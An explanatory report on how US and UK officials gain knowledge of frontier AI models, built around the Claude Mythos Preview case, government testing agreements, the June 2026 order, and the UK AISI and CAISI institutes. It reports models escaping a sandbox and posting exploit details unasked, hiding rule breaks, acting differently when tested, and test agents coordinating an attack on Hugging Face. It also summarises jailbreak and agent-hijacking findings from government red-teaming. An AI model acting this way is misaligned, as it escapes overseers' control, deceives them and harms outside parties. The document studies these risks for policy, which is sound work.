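# How governments learn what frontier AI labs know without leaking the labs' secrets

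## What do frontier labs know that governments do not?

Frontier labs are companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI are the best known. A lab usually works with a new model for weeks or months before anyone outside can use it. In that time its staff learn what the model can do, how well its safety measures hold and what goes wrong when people rely on it. Officials responsible for banks, power grids and government computers tend to learn these things later, often from the lab itself. The knowledge gap is the difference between what a lab knows about its models and what officials know.

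Governments have good reasons to narrow the gap, but also some reasons not to close it entirely. Some of what a lab knows is worth a lot of money to its rivals, and some of it would help criminals or hostile states. Sharing a secret with more people also makes it more likely to leak, whether through theft, carelessness, legal disclosure, onward sharing or a change of job. The practical problem is to give officials enough information to act on while sharing as few secrets as possible.

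### The Mythos case

A well-documented example of the gap dates from spring 2026 and concerns Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that now has successors. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which describes the model and its test results, reports that early signs of very strong general capabilities appeared during training. Anthropic therefore held a 24-hour internal safety review, its first of this kind, then opened an early version to its staff on 24 February. In testing, the model found and exploited "zero-days", flaws unknown to a program's developers, in major operating systems and web browsers without human help.

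The earliest dated report of a warning to the government is Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), published on 29 March, 33 days after internal use began. It reported that Anthropic was privately telling top officials that the model made large-scale cyberattacks much more likely in 2026. Some officials may have heard sooner. On 10 April, Fortune (2026) wrote that the warnings had begun at least a month earlier, but it cited Axios, whose report was then only twelve days old. The press learned about the model at about the same time as the government. Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* recounted that a misconfigured publishing system exposed Anthropic's draft announcement in late March.

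In early April, Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent questioned the heads of the large AI companies on a call. *How Anthropic's Mythos threw the White House AI strategy into chaos* (Ramkumar, Schwartz and Andrews, 2026) traces Vance's alarm partly to a White House briefing shortly before the call. Vance worried that small-town banks, hospitals and water plants could not withstand attacks by AI models like Mythos.

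Anthropic announced Mythos on 7 April and withheld it from general release. It gave the model to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations so that they could fix their own software first. On the same day, Bessent and Federal Reserve chairman Jerome Powell called in the heads of the largest US banks, according to heise online's *US government met with AI manufacturers before Mythos preview rollout*. An Anthropic spokesperson told reporters that the company had briefed senior officials before any external release. This is hard to check, because Anthropic declined to tell The Verge (2026) which officials it had briefed. Anthropic's announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), says that many partners had already been using the model for several weeks, so their access dates back to about the time of the first reported warnings.

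A second gap then opened inside the government. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) defends civilian federal networks and advises the operators of critical infrastructure. Before the launch, Anthropic had briefed CISA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests frontier models. Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) reported that agencies were still negotiating for access nine days after the announcement. On 21 April, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that CISA still could not use the model, although the National Security Agency (NSA) could and CAISI was reportedly testing it. In June, Defense One (2026) cited a report from the week before that access was imminent. Federal technology leaders were complaining in private that the White House cyber office had told them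 too little about using the model. The California Cybersecurity Integration Center's bulletin of 28 April, *Anthropic Claude Mythos* (2026), gave the release date as 14 April, a week after the actual date.

Policy moved just as unevenly. Officials asked Anthropic to hold off on giving Mythos to more organisations. Then, hours before the planned signing, the president pulled a draft executive order on testing, according to *AI Cyber Risks Are Testing the Office Built to Coordinate Them* (Frazier, 2026). He later signed the June 2026 order, which set up a voluntary framework for access before release. Britain formed its own view sooner. Its AI Security Institute (UK AISI) had published test results by 14 April, when the software developer Willison (2026) linked to them.

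On the public record, the lab was up to five weeks ahead of the most senior US officials, counting from first internal use, and more than three months ahead of the main civilian cyber agency's hands-on knowledge. The five-week figure is rough because Anthropic did not know everything about Mythos on 24 February, but had seen signs earlier, during training.

### Six kinds of lab knowledge

The information Anthropic had in those weeks falls into six kinds, which differ in whom a leak would hurt and how an official could use them.

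*Measured capabilities* are the results of tests. Mythos scored 0.83 on CyberGym, a set of 1,507 tasks in which a model must reproduce known flaws in real software. Anthropic's previous best model scored 0.67. An early leak of such a score hurts the lab a little, since it alerts rivals to a new model before release. Results about the state's own defences are more sensitive. *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (Finley, 2026) reports that an official told the Associated Press in June that Mythos had found vulnerabilities in highly secure US government systems within hours. A list of those flaws would be very useful to a foreign intelligence service. Officials can use capability results to warn companies, order faster repairs or argue for a delayed release.

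*Model weights* are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who copies them has the model. If they were stolen, the lab would lose sole control of its product, the public would face an attacker with the same tool, and the state would lose a lead over its adversaries. Platformer noted that the incentive to steal Anthropic's weights had just risen sharply. Officials seldom need the weights, because testers can give tasks to a model that stays on the lab's computers. But they do need a copy on site to run a model on an isolated classified network. The Energy Department's laboratories were the first to host frontier models in classified settings, according to Horizon's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*.

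*Algorithmic secrets* are unpublished methods that make training cheaper or models more capable. Mythos improved on its predecessors by more than expected from the earlier trend, which Anthropic attributed to "factors other than AI-accelerated R&D". A competitor who learned those factors could catch up, which would harm the lab first, and also the state if the competitor were foreign. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a research agenda (Barnett and Scher, 2025), treats protecting weights and protecting algorithmic secrets as separate problems. This makes sense because weights are a very large file whose movement a lab can watch for, while a method may be short enough to explain in a conversation. An official could use algorithmic secrets to estimate how soon other developers will reach the same capability, but could also make a decent estimate without them. For example, Alex Stamos, a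 former head of security at Facebook, told Platformer that freely downloadable models were about six months behind at finding bugs.

*Safeguard designs* cover the training and filters that make a model refuse or block dangerous requests. For Mythos, Anthropic built classifiers that sort suspicious use into three groups: uses that are almost never innocent, such as writing computer worms; risky but sometimes legitimate work, such as developing exploits; and everyday security work, such as looking for vulnerabilities. A leak would mainly harm the public, because a person who knows what a filter looks for can word requests to avoid it. Officials want to know whether the safeguards are strong enough for a wider release, and a summary from the lab is weak evidence of that. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) describes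 how Anthropic and OpenAI gave UK AISI and CAISI non-public versions of their classifiers. The government testers found ways past them, including universal jailbreaks, which are prompts that defeat safeguards across many kinds of request. The labs used the findings to strengthen the filters.

An *internal deployment* is a lab's use of a model within the company, often before releasing it or without ever releasing it. Anthropic's staff came to use Mythos broadly, often giving it more powers and less human supervision than earlier models had. Charnock and colleagues list what a lab could reveal about such use: the tasks involved, how long a model works without human direction, what share of changes to the training system a human expert reviews, and what share of computing power internal models use. Rivals could infer a lab's strategy from the details, and evidence of weak supervision could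 embarrass the lab. Officials could use the same details to see how much AI is speeding up AI research and whether oversight needs to begin before release. Charnock and colleagues propose that labs publish summaries and share the specifics only with regulators and trusted outsiders, which some new reporting laws make possible.

*Incidents and near misses* are the sixth kind. Anthropic counted a few dozen significant ones during internal use of Mythos, nearly all involving earlier versions of the model. In one test, a simulated user told the model to break out of a sealed computer and send a message to the researcher in charge. It did both, gaining broad internet access in the process, and then, unasked, posted details of its exploit on several obscure public websites. In rarer cases, the model broke a rule and hid the fact. Publicity mainly harms the lab's reputation, though an exact account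 of an exploit could also help an attacker. An official who hears of an incident can ask whether other labs have the same problem and warn organisations that are about to adopt the model.

Labs do not know all of this from the start. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* points out that the most concerning behaviour came to light only in monitored internal use, after the 24-hour review in February. An official who sat in on that review would therefore have missed the most useful information. Anthropic conceded that it had not known the level of risk when it first deployed the model.

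### Conclusions and the secrets behind them

Many official decisions require knowing only what a model can do. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, for example, reports that Mythos succeeded at 73% of expert-level hacking exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. Mythos was also the first model to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which would take a person an estimated 20 hours. It succeeded in three of ten attempts. Based on these results, the institute advised organisations to install security updates, control who has access and keep full logs. Organisations can follow that advice, and ministers can fund it, without knowing how Anthropic trained the model.

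A lab can even commit to a secret in public without revealing it. For many of the flaws that Mythos found, Anthropic published a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint computed from the full description. The hash reveals nothing useful about the flaw, but once the flaw is repaired and the description is published, anyone can check that the description matches the hash.

A test's conclusion is less useful without the conditions of the test. UK AISI's simulated networks had no active defenders, so the institute could not say whether Mythos would succeed against a well-protected target. Accounts of the tests on US government systems differ. Senator Mark Warner told a hearing on 11 June that, according to the head of the NSA, the model "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours. The official who spoke to the Associated Press said that it had identified certain vulnerabilities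 within hours, but that this did not mean it could exploit them in that time. The two findings call for different responses, and someone who hears only the conclusion cannot tell which is right.

Who draws the conclusion also matters. Critics have long suspected labs of calling their products dangerous to advertise them, and UK AISI's results carried weight because Anthropic had not produced them. Some tasks also require the secret itself. For example, a programmer who is told only that a flaw exists cannot repair it.

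### Know-how

Test scores, incident reports and descriptions of safeguards can all go into a document. Tacit knowledge, the skill and judgment that people acquire by doing the work, is harder to write down, and capability testing depends on it heavily. UK AISI, which has been building cyber tests since 2023, found that Mythos kept improving as testers let it generate more text, up to their limit of 100 million tokens (word fragments). The institute expected further gains beyond that limit. A less experienced team might stop early, record a lower score and report in good faith that the model was safer than it is.

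Charnock and colleagues give an example from inside Anthropic. David Rein of METR, an independent evaluator, spent three weeks attacking part of the system the lab uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. A report can list those vulnerabilities, but a government could get Rein's sense of where such systems tend to be weak only by hiring or borrowing somebody with similar experience.

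Such people are scarce in the US government. Horizon, which places technical specialists in federal offices, calls expertise in both AI and security extremely scarce, though it has an interest in saying so. Frazier's account also suggests a shortage. The White House cyber office has 85 staff, and its director, Sean Cairncross, acknowledged at a confirmation hearing that he had no technical background in the field. CISA had lost more than a third of its workforce by April. A department this short of expertise can have no one able to judge even an excellent document it receives.

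### Channels and tests

Six channels carry knowledge from labs to officials:

- Pre-deployment access lets a government test a model before the public can use it.
- AI safety institutes, government bodies with technical staff that test advanced AI, build up skill from one model to the next.
- Classified briefings let people with a security clearance, official permission to see secret information, discuss what neither side would publish.
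- Secondments and exchanges post staff temporarily to another organisation, and their know-how goes with them.
- Legal duties to report oblige a lab to disclose specified facts whether or not it wants to.
- Some methods answer an official's question without handing over the secret, for instance through an intermediary, an outside evaluator or auditor that inspects the material and passes on only its conclusions.

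It helps to compare them on what gets through, how quickly, what can leak, and from which side. CISA received a briefing on Mythos but not the model itself, so it could warn others but could not use the model to search its own networks. Speed matters because a warning is most useful before attackers have the same capability. The draft announcement leaked from Anthropic, not from any government.

The last test is who controls the content, and in spring 2026 that was largely Anthropic. It chose which officials to brief, and its confidentiality terms limited what the organisations using Mythos could pass on. Tech Brew's *Anthropic loosens the lid on Mythos* reported that the company later loosened those terms so that the organisations could share findings with other security teams, regulators and the public. Jonathan Iwry, a fellow at the Wharton Accountable AI Lab, told Fortune that the most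 striking part of the affair was "how reliant we are on the judgment of a handful of private actors".

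## How do governments test models before release, and what have they learned?

Pre-deployment access lets officials gather evidence about a model themselves instead of relying on the lab's account. In the United States and Britain, this access depends on the lab's consent, and most tests follow the same steps. The lab and the government sign an agreement, and the lab supplies one or more versions of the model, along with whatever documents and tools it is willing to share. Government staff test the model and report their findings, then the lab makes changes and releases the model. Testing often continues after release.

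### The agreements

The first US agreements date from August 2024, when CAISI was called the US AI Safety Institute. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the part of the Commerce Department that houses the institute, announced them in *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. The institute signed separate memoranda of understanding with OpenAI and Anthropic. Each gave the institute access to the company's major new models before and after release and provided for joint research on how to measure and reduce risks. The institute also planned to suggest safety improvements to the two labs, working closely with its British counterpart.

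Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI also signed testing agreements with CAISI on 5 May 2026, a month after the Mythos announcement. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased state-of-the-art models. That total is hard to interpret because the agreements cover assessments both before and after release, and NIST did not break it down by timing, company or model. CAISI had also renegotiated its earlier partnerships to match the new administration's AI policy. The Business Software Alliance, the software industry's trade body, has long wanted testing to happen at the federal level and welcomed the agreements in Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models*.

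Both announcements are short and cover access, research and feedback to the labs. The 2026 one adds that testing can take place in classified facilities and that evaluators from other agencies may take part. On data, they state only a general aim of sharing information. Neither limits how long the government may keep a model's outputs or a lab's documents, or specifies which agencies may see the results and whether the public ever will. Neither mentions a minimum period of access or what happens if testers find something serious a week before launch. The full agreements may settle some of these points, but outsiders cannot check.

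### The model and the access

A publicly released model refuses many dangerous requests, so a tester who asks it for help with a biological weapon mostly learns how good the refusals are. To find out how much help the model could give, the tester needs a version that does not refuse, which labs call "helpful-only". NIST reports that developers frequently supply CAISI with models whose safeguards they have reduced or removed.

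Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the company gave both institutes model versions ranging from completely unprotected to fully safeguarded. Testers developed an attack on an unprotected version first, then refined it against stronger and stronger defences. The helpful-only versions also made it easier to measure capability and to judge how harmful an answer was.

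Testers receive more than the model. Anthropic gave them the design of its safeguards, a record of known weaknesses, detailed content rules and live scores from its classifiers. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) lists similar help for the British institute: prototype safeguards, internal guidance on biological misuse, and the written reasoning of the models that monitor conversations for danger. OpenAI also switched off some protections on request so that testers could examine one component at a time, and it disabled the system that bans suspicious accounts.

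This makes testing much faster, because the testers know where to look, but it also makes the results harder to interpret. A criminal would have none of this help, and OpenAI says some of the failures would have been much harder to find without it. The findings therefore show where a defence can break, but not how often real attackers break it.

Deep access also poses the greatest risk to secrets. An unprotected model, a list of known weaknesses and a description of what the filters look for would together greatly help someone plan an attack. Neither lab mentioned a leak in its account of the joint work, but both were writing to promote it.

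### What the safeguard tests found

In July 2025, CAISI examined ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that browses the web and operates software on a user's behalf. The team used early access to learn how the system was built, then attacked the released version and found two previously unknown security flaws. At first the team thought other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker. It then combined them with agent hijacking, a technique that plants new instructions in material an AI agent reads while working. The combined attack succeeded about half the time. Under certain conditions, it would have let a skilled attacker take over the computers the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of hearing about them.

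Early access had prepared CAISI's testers, but they found this only after customers were already using ChatGPT Agent.

UK AISI's work with OpenAI began earlier and lasted longer. From May 2025, specialists in biosecurity and in attacking AI systems looked for universal jailbreaks that would get past the protections against biological misuse. They tested a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and they tested it again. The two teams met about once a week during a period that included the launches of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August.

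UK AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. OpenAI responded to some by changing the product, and to others by changing how it enforced its rules or by retraining classifiers. It also closed gaps in the product's configuration that had let harmful material pass without triggering moderation. By the end, a universal jailbreak required sophisticated methods, and developing one set off so many warnings that a real attacker would probably have lost the account before finishing.

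Both institutes tested Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, the filters that protect its Claude models against jailbreaks, on models including Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. They defeated early versions with misleading text, disguised requests and software that automatically refined weak attacks into strong ones. Anthropic patched the weakness to misleading text and updated the filters to detect disguised requests. After one universal jailbreak, Anthropic concluded that a patch would stop only that attack, so it restructured the safeguards to deal with the whole class of attacks.

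Nearly all of this information comes from the labs, which chose what to disclose. UK AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirms that the institute had in-depth access, including to non-public tools, but refers readers to the companies' posts for the findings. NIST did the same for CAISI. Neither the labs nor the institutes published failure rates from before and after the fixes, so outsiders cannot judge how much safer the products became. The labs' accounts are still good evidence that the tests changed the products, since a company has little reason to invent weaknesses in its own defences.

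Both labs concluded that continuous work finds more than a single test before launch. Anthropic kept up daily communication at critical times and found that outside teams uncovered more complex weaknesses as they got to know the system.

### What a capability test measures

In a safeguard test, testers look for ways past a model's defences, while a capability test measures what the model can do without those defences. For example, UK AISI's published capability tests of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 used two designs. In capture-the-flag exercises, a model must break into a system to retrieve hidden text. In a cyber range, it must work its way through a simulated network, where each step depends on the earlier ones.

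Mythos completed the 32-step corporate network attack three times in ten. It averaged 22 steps per run, against 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, according to the AI Security Institute. The average describes a typical run better than a count of completed attacks, which would have put Opus at zero even though it usually got halfway.

The simulation was easier than a real attack. The Decoder notes that it contained no security software, and that the model faced no consequences for actions that would have set off an alarm on a real network. UK AISI concluded only that Mythos could attack small, poorly defended business networks on its own once someone had given it access. The institute plans to add monitoring and live defenders to later tests.

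Publishing results in this detail lets other governments and companies act on them. The United States has published less. According to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which cites the Wall Street Journal, officials told CAISI in June 2026 to pause its public reports while the administration implemented the new executive order.

### The June 2026 order

Under the CAISI agreements, each lab negotiated its own terms with a civilian testing body. The White House's June 2026 order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, made the intelligence and security agencies more central to the system. Section 3 gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to produce a test and a framework. The Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, has only a consulting role.

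A classified benchmarking process measures a model's advanced cyber capabilities. The agencies set a threshold, and the Director of the NSA decides whether a model has crossed it, in consultation with the National Cyber Director, the president's science and technology adviser, the head of CISA and others. A model above the threshold is called a covered frontier model. The agencies may share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

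Under the voluntary framework, a developer can ask the government whether a model it is developing is covered. It can give the government access to a covered model, subject to confidentiality and intellectual-property protections, for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". It can also work with the government to choose those partners, who would get early access to protect critical infrastructure.

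News reports usually describe this as 30 days before public release, but the order counts back from the first release to partners, which may come well before the public one. The difference would have mattered for Mythos, which Anthropic's partners had been using for several weeks before the April announcement. Under the order, the government could have had the model for up to 30 days before the partners did. *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing*, a commentary on the order, notes that an earlier draft allowed up to 90 days, and supports the cut because 90 days is longer than a whole product cycle.

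The order's threshold covers only cyber capabilities, so it is narrower than CAISI's testing. OpenAI reported in 2025 that CAISI had been evaluating its models for chemical and biological risks as well as cyber ones. A model that was mediocre at hacking but posed a serious biological risk would fall below the order's threshold, and only testing under the older agreements would identify the danger.

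Section 3 also includes a disclaimer that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing a model. Just Security points out that the president could not lawfully have created such a requirement without an existing statute, which the order does not invoke, or a new one from Congress.

Participation soon began to look less than optional. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to force two Anthropic models off the market. On 26 June, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 as a limited preview for a small group of partners and said it was doing so at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. OpenAI made the model generally available on 9 July, the day after reports that the administration had approved the release. Center for American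 Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that OpenAI could hardly have missed what had happened to Anthropic.

The centre is a left-leaning think tank and a fierce critic of the administration, but Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute used the same phrase, "de facto licensing regime", in Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns*. Labs appear to have no legal duty to submit a model but a strong commercial reason to do so. Google announced on 21 July that it had shown the government its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*).

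### The unpublished framework

The administration finished the framework by its deadline at the start of August. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The next day, officials went through the text with invited companies. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that there was no plan to publish it. Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) found that it was still unpublished in mid-October.

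People at the meetings have disclosed some of the framework's contents. Axios reported that it defines a covered frontier model as a closed model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define "state of the art" or "national security risk". This sounds broader than the order's cyber threshold, though it is hard to tell from a second-hand summary. Open models, whose weights anyone can download, are exempt. The Daily Signal reported that officials were considering whether to include them.

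During the review, the government would store models in high-security environments, restrict which employees could use them and log access in detail. These are sensible protections against a leak, but they suggest that the government may hold copies of the models. That would be riskier for a lab than letting testers send tasks to a model on the lab's own computers.

The case for secrecy is strongest for the benchmark. If a lab knew the test questions, it could train a model to score just under the threshold. The results could also reveal which kinds of attack the United States finds hardest to stop. According to a column in Semafor, the real purpose of the reviews is to give the government a head start on new capabilities, which has strategic value for cyber offence and defence and is worth keeping private. But there may not be much to hide yet, according to the same column, because nobody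 knows how to certify a model as safe.

Most critics accept a classified benchmark but object to hiding the rules around it. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) compares the framework with export controls. For decades, the government has published the encryption strength or processor performance at which a product needs a licence, while keeping its assessment methods classified. De Mooy wants the same for AI: public capability categories that trigger a review, a fixed time limit after which release is the default, written reasons, and yearly figures on how many models the government reviewed and what it decided.

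Secrecy also causes practical problems for the reviews. Lawyers at Ropes & Gray warn that developers may not know in advance whether a model will count as covered. Companies that officials have not briefed may decline to take part because they don't know what they would be agreeing to. Outsiders also cannot check the NSA's work. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the agency's director both sets the standard and decides who meets it. It proposes that federally funded research centres, which already have secure facilities and take no money from AI developers, assess models independently while the government keeps the final decision.

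The critics have the stronger case on the framework, because the administration has never classified it. A White House official told Axios that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone", which is not a security reason. On 1 September, the non-profit Protect Democracy sued four agencies for the text under the Freedom of Information Act. Its *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026) asks for the rules, the participants and the criteria for choosing partners, and expressly excludes the classified benchmark and thresholds.

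Some in Congress want to put oversight under civilian leadership. Representative Lori Trahan, a sponsor of a bill to do this, told Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, that oversight belongs "where it can be seen and questioned". But the NSA wants access to all AI models and is taking a key role in the new programme, according to DiMolfetta (2026) in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*. The agency's deputy director did not say which companies had joined.

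### What a test before release misses

Thirty days may be enough to run existing capability tests, but it leaves little time to build new ones, or for a lab to redesign a filter and have the testers attack it again. UK AISI's work on OpenAI's biological safeguards ran for about three months and across two launches, and much of its value came from repeated rounds of attack and repair. De Mooy notes that even the length of the window is uncertain, because the GPT-5.6 episode showed that nobody had defined when the thirty days start, what justifies an extension or what happens when they run out.

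Test results can also go out of date within weeks because models keep changing. On 13 May 2026, a month after its first results, UK AISI published tests of a newer version of Mythos Preview. Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, reports that the newer version completed the 32-step attack in six of ten attempts, up from three. With so few attempts, two equally capable versions could easily differ by that much. The newer version also completed another simulation, called Cooling Tower, in three of ten attempts. That result is less likely to be due to chance, because no model had completed the simulation before.

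Tests become outdated just as quickly, because once a model can finish both of an institute's simulations, they are less useful for telling a strong model from a stronger one. UK AISI also tracks how quickly cyber capabilities are growing. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that in November 2025 the institute estimated they were doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 every 4.7 months. Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded the faster trend. UK AISI could not tell whether this was a lasting change or a single jump.

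In August, officials encouraged companies to submit models as close to their final form as possible, according to Axios. Findings from a near-final model are more likely to apply to the version the public gets, but they come close to launch, when changes are hardest to make and the lab has less time to make them. Testing at several stages, as both institutes did with Anthropic's classifiers, can provide both early findings and more accurate later ones, but it takes more staff and more of the lab's time.

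Testers who receive a finished model can see how it behaves but not how the lab made it. The labs' lists of what they shared in 2025 describe safeguards in detail but include nothing about training data or training methods, which are among their most valuable secrets. This gives officials less warning of new abilities. Anthropic saw the first signs of Mythos's unusual abilities during training, and testers can't run a benchmark until there is a model to test. A rule based on the computing power used in training would give earlier notice, since a lab knows that figure in advance. De Mooy considers it a useful screen but a poor measure of danger, because more efficient methods and additional training that uses little computing power can make a model more capable without crossing the threshold.

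The order has a larger gap for models that a lab does not plan to release, because its 30-day period counts back from a planned release and so never applies to them. CAISI's agreements are better in this respect, since some of its evaluations covered models that were unreleased at the time. It is not publicly known whether any lab has shown CAISI a model that it never meant to sell.

In July 2026, AI models undergoing internal tests at OpenAI escaped their test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. Protect Democracy cites an independent analysis which found that about 1,200 AI agents had coordinated on an unauthorised message board and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. The damage occurred before any question of release arose, and it came from many agents working together, which De Mooy had identified as a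 blind spot of reviews that examine one model at a time. OpenAI and evaluators it had invited in gave the public a detailed account within about six weeks. Outsiders still cannot tell whether the government's own review would look for this kind of behaviour.

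## What does a permanent AI safety institute add?

A single test covers one model at one time. A permanent AI safety institute keeps its staff and many of its tests from one model to the next, so it can compare rival labs, measure how fast AI is improving, do its own research and help ministers judge what a lab tells them. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) traces the British institute to a 2023 meeting between the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Sunak recalled that the pace of development surprised even the lab heads. He announced the institute that November, and the United States and at least seven other countries have formed similar bodies.

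### Comparison and memory

In July 2026, the British and American institutes spent a week testing the hacking skills of Kimi K3, a new model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. According to their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the model completed an average of 17 steps in the 32-step simulated attack that UK AISI had also used on Mythos, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. The institutes also ran ExploitBench, which gives a model 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser and measures how far it gets towards a working attack. Kimi K3 never gained full control over what the target runs, while the leading models did so in an average of 20 of the 41 cases.

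A lab would struggle to make this comparison. The institutes tested the American models with system-level safeguards switched off, and a lab is unlikely to give a competitor a model without those safeguards. A government institute can get such models from several labs, and so can an outside evaluator that all the labs trust.

Old results make new ones more useful. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February, averaged 16 steps in UK AISI's April results, so Kimi K3 was about five months behind on this exercise. CAISI similarly found that the overall cyber capabilities of GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, were close to those of Opus 4.6. Anyone can download GLM-5.2, and Moonshot planned to release Kimi K3's weights too. An official deciding how quickly hospitals or banks must repair their software can use a lag of four or five months more easily than a test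 score.

CAISI also combines results from many benchmarks into one scale, so it can compare models even if it ran somewhat different tests on them. Its method draws on item response theory, which exam designers use to estimate each candidate's ability and each question's difficulty together. A rise of 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. If one model has an even chance of solving a task, a model rated 400 points higher would solve it about ten times in eleven. The estimate for Kimi K3 is less certain than the others because it comes from ExploitBench alone.

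The British institute has a longer record to draw on. It tested 16 models in its first year, according to Hersey's *UK AI Safety Institute tests 16 models in first year* (2024). By November 2025 it had tested more than 30, a minister told the House of Lords (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence Legislation*, 2025). The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes a public survey of trends in AI capabilities based on two years of this testing. The institute has also compared new open models with results from internal tests it ran in 2025.

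The drawback is that such an institute collects the secrets of competing companies in one place. A thief who got into its systems might find unprotected models and lists of weaknesses from several labs.

### Research and advice

Some of the institutes' research is about whether tests can be trusted. UK AISI studies whether models recognise when they are being tested and change their behaviour, according to The New York Times. If they do, a reassuring result may be weak evidence of how the model acts in ordinary use. A lab may do similar research, but it has a commercial interest in the answer. UK AISI also gives away its testing software and has more than £15 million for research grants.

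CAISI has put more of its public effort into guidance. In November 2026 it released a draft on measuring "uplift", the extra ability a person gains from using AI, and NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) invites comments on it. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI.) A month earlier, CAISI had worked on *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026), which sets out ten voluntary practices for labs whose AI agents do things nobody told them to do during training or testing.

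That document defines a control incident as significant uninstructed action by an AI agent that compromises the limits its operator has set, and it defines near misses separately. Officials need common definitions because each lab now counts incidents in its own way. If Anthropic reports a few dozen and a rival reports three, officials can't tell whether the rival is safer or just counts fewer things. The document leaves a common severity score for later, so comparisons would still be rough even if every lab adopted the guidance.

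Advice to ministers is harder to observe, but the British institute is well placed to give it. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the prime minister's AI adviser. Its interim director, Adam Beaumont, was chief AI officer at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. When a lab warns the government about a new model, both can judge the warning against the institute's tests of earlier models. CAISI has respected experts too, including Paul Christiano, who once led work on model alignment at OpenAI. But Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out that nobody in the federal government or at the labs has to listen to them.

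### The two institutes compared

| | UK AISI | CAISI |
|---|---|---|
| Parent body | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | NIST, in the Commerce Department |
| Budget | £66 million a year | $10 million a year, plus about $5 million from a loan in 2026 |
| Staff | More than 100 technical staff | Less than a third of the British number |
| Power over labs | None | None |
| Security links | National Cyber Security Centre, defence laboratory, Home Office | NSA, CISA, defence and energy departments |
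| Publications | Results for named models, trend reports and research, though it keeps much private | Since June 2026, mainly assessments of Chinese models and general guidance |
| What labs withhold | Reportedly, how they train their best models | Not publicly known in full |

The United States has most of the leading labs but spends far less than Britain on examining them. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, puts CAISI's budget at about one eighth of its British counterpart's, while Transformer puts the British institute's funding at almost six times CAISI's. The estimates differ because only Transformer counts a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, spread over two years.

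The staff figures are less precise. The New York Times counted roughly 100 employees at UK AISI in May, while the institute itself claims more than 100 technical staff, plus policy and operations teams. Transformer's ratio suggests that CAISI has a few dozen people.

Neither institute can make a lab submit a model or repair a fault. CAISI took a new name in the autumn, and its official description under that name, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, mentions only voluntary agreements and limits the evaluations CAISI leads to unclassified ones. The June 2026 order gave the classified cyber benchmark to other agencies, so CAISI is not in charge of the most sensitive tests, despite its formal links to the security services. In Britain, the institute works with the National Cyber Security Centre and the defence laboratory, and a statement to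 UK Parliament announced a joint team with the Home Office to study criminal misuse.

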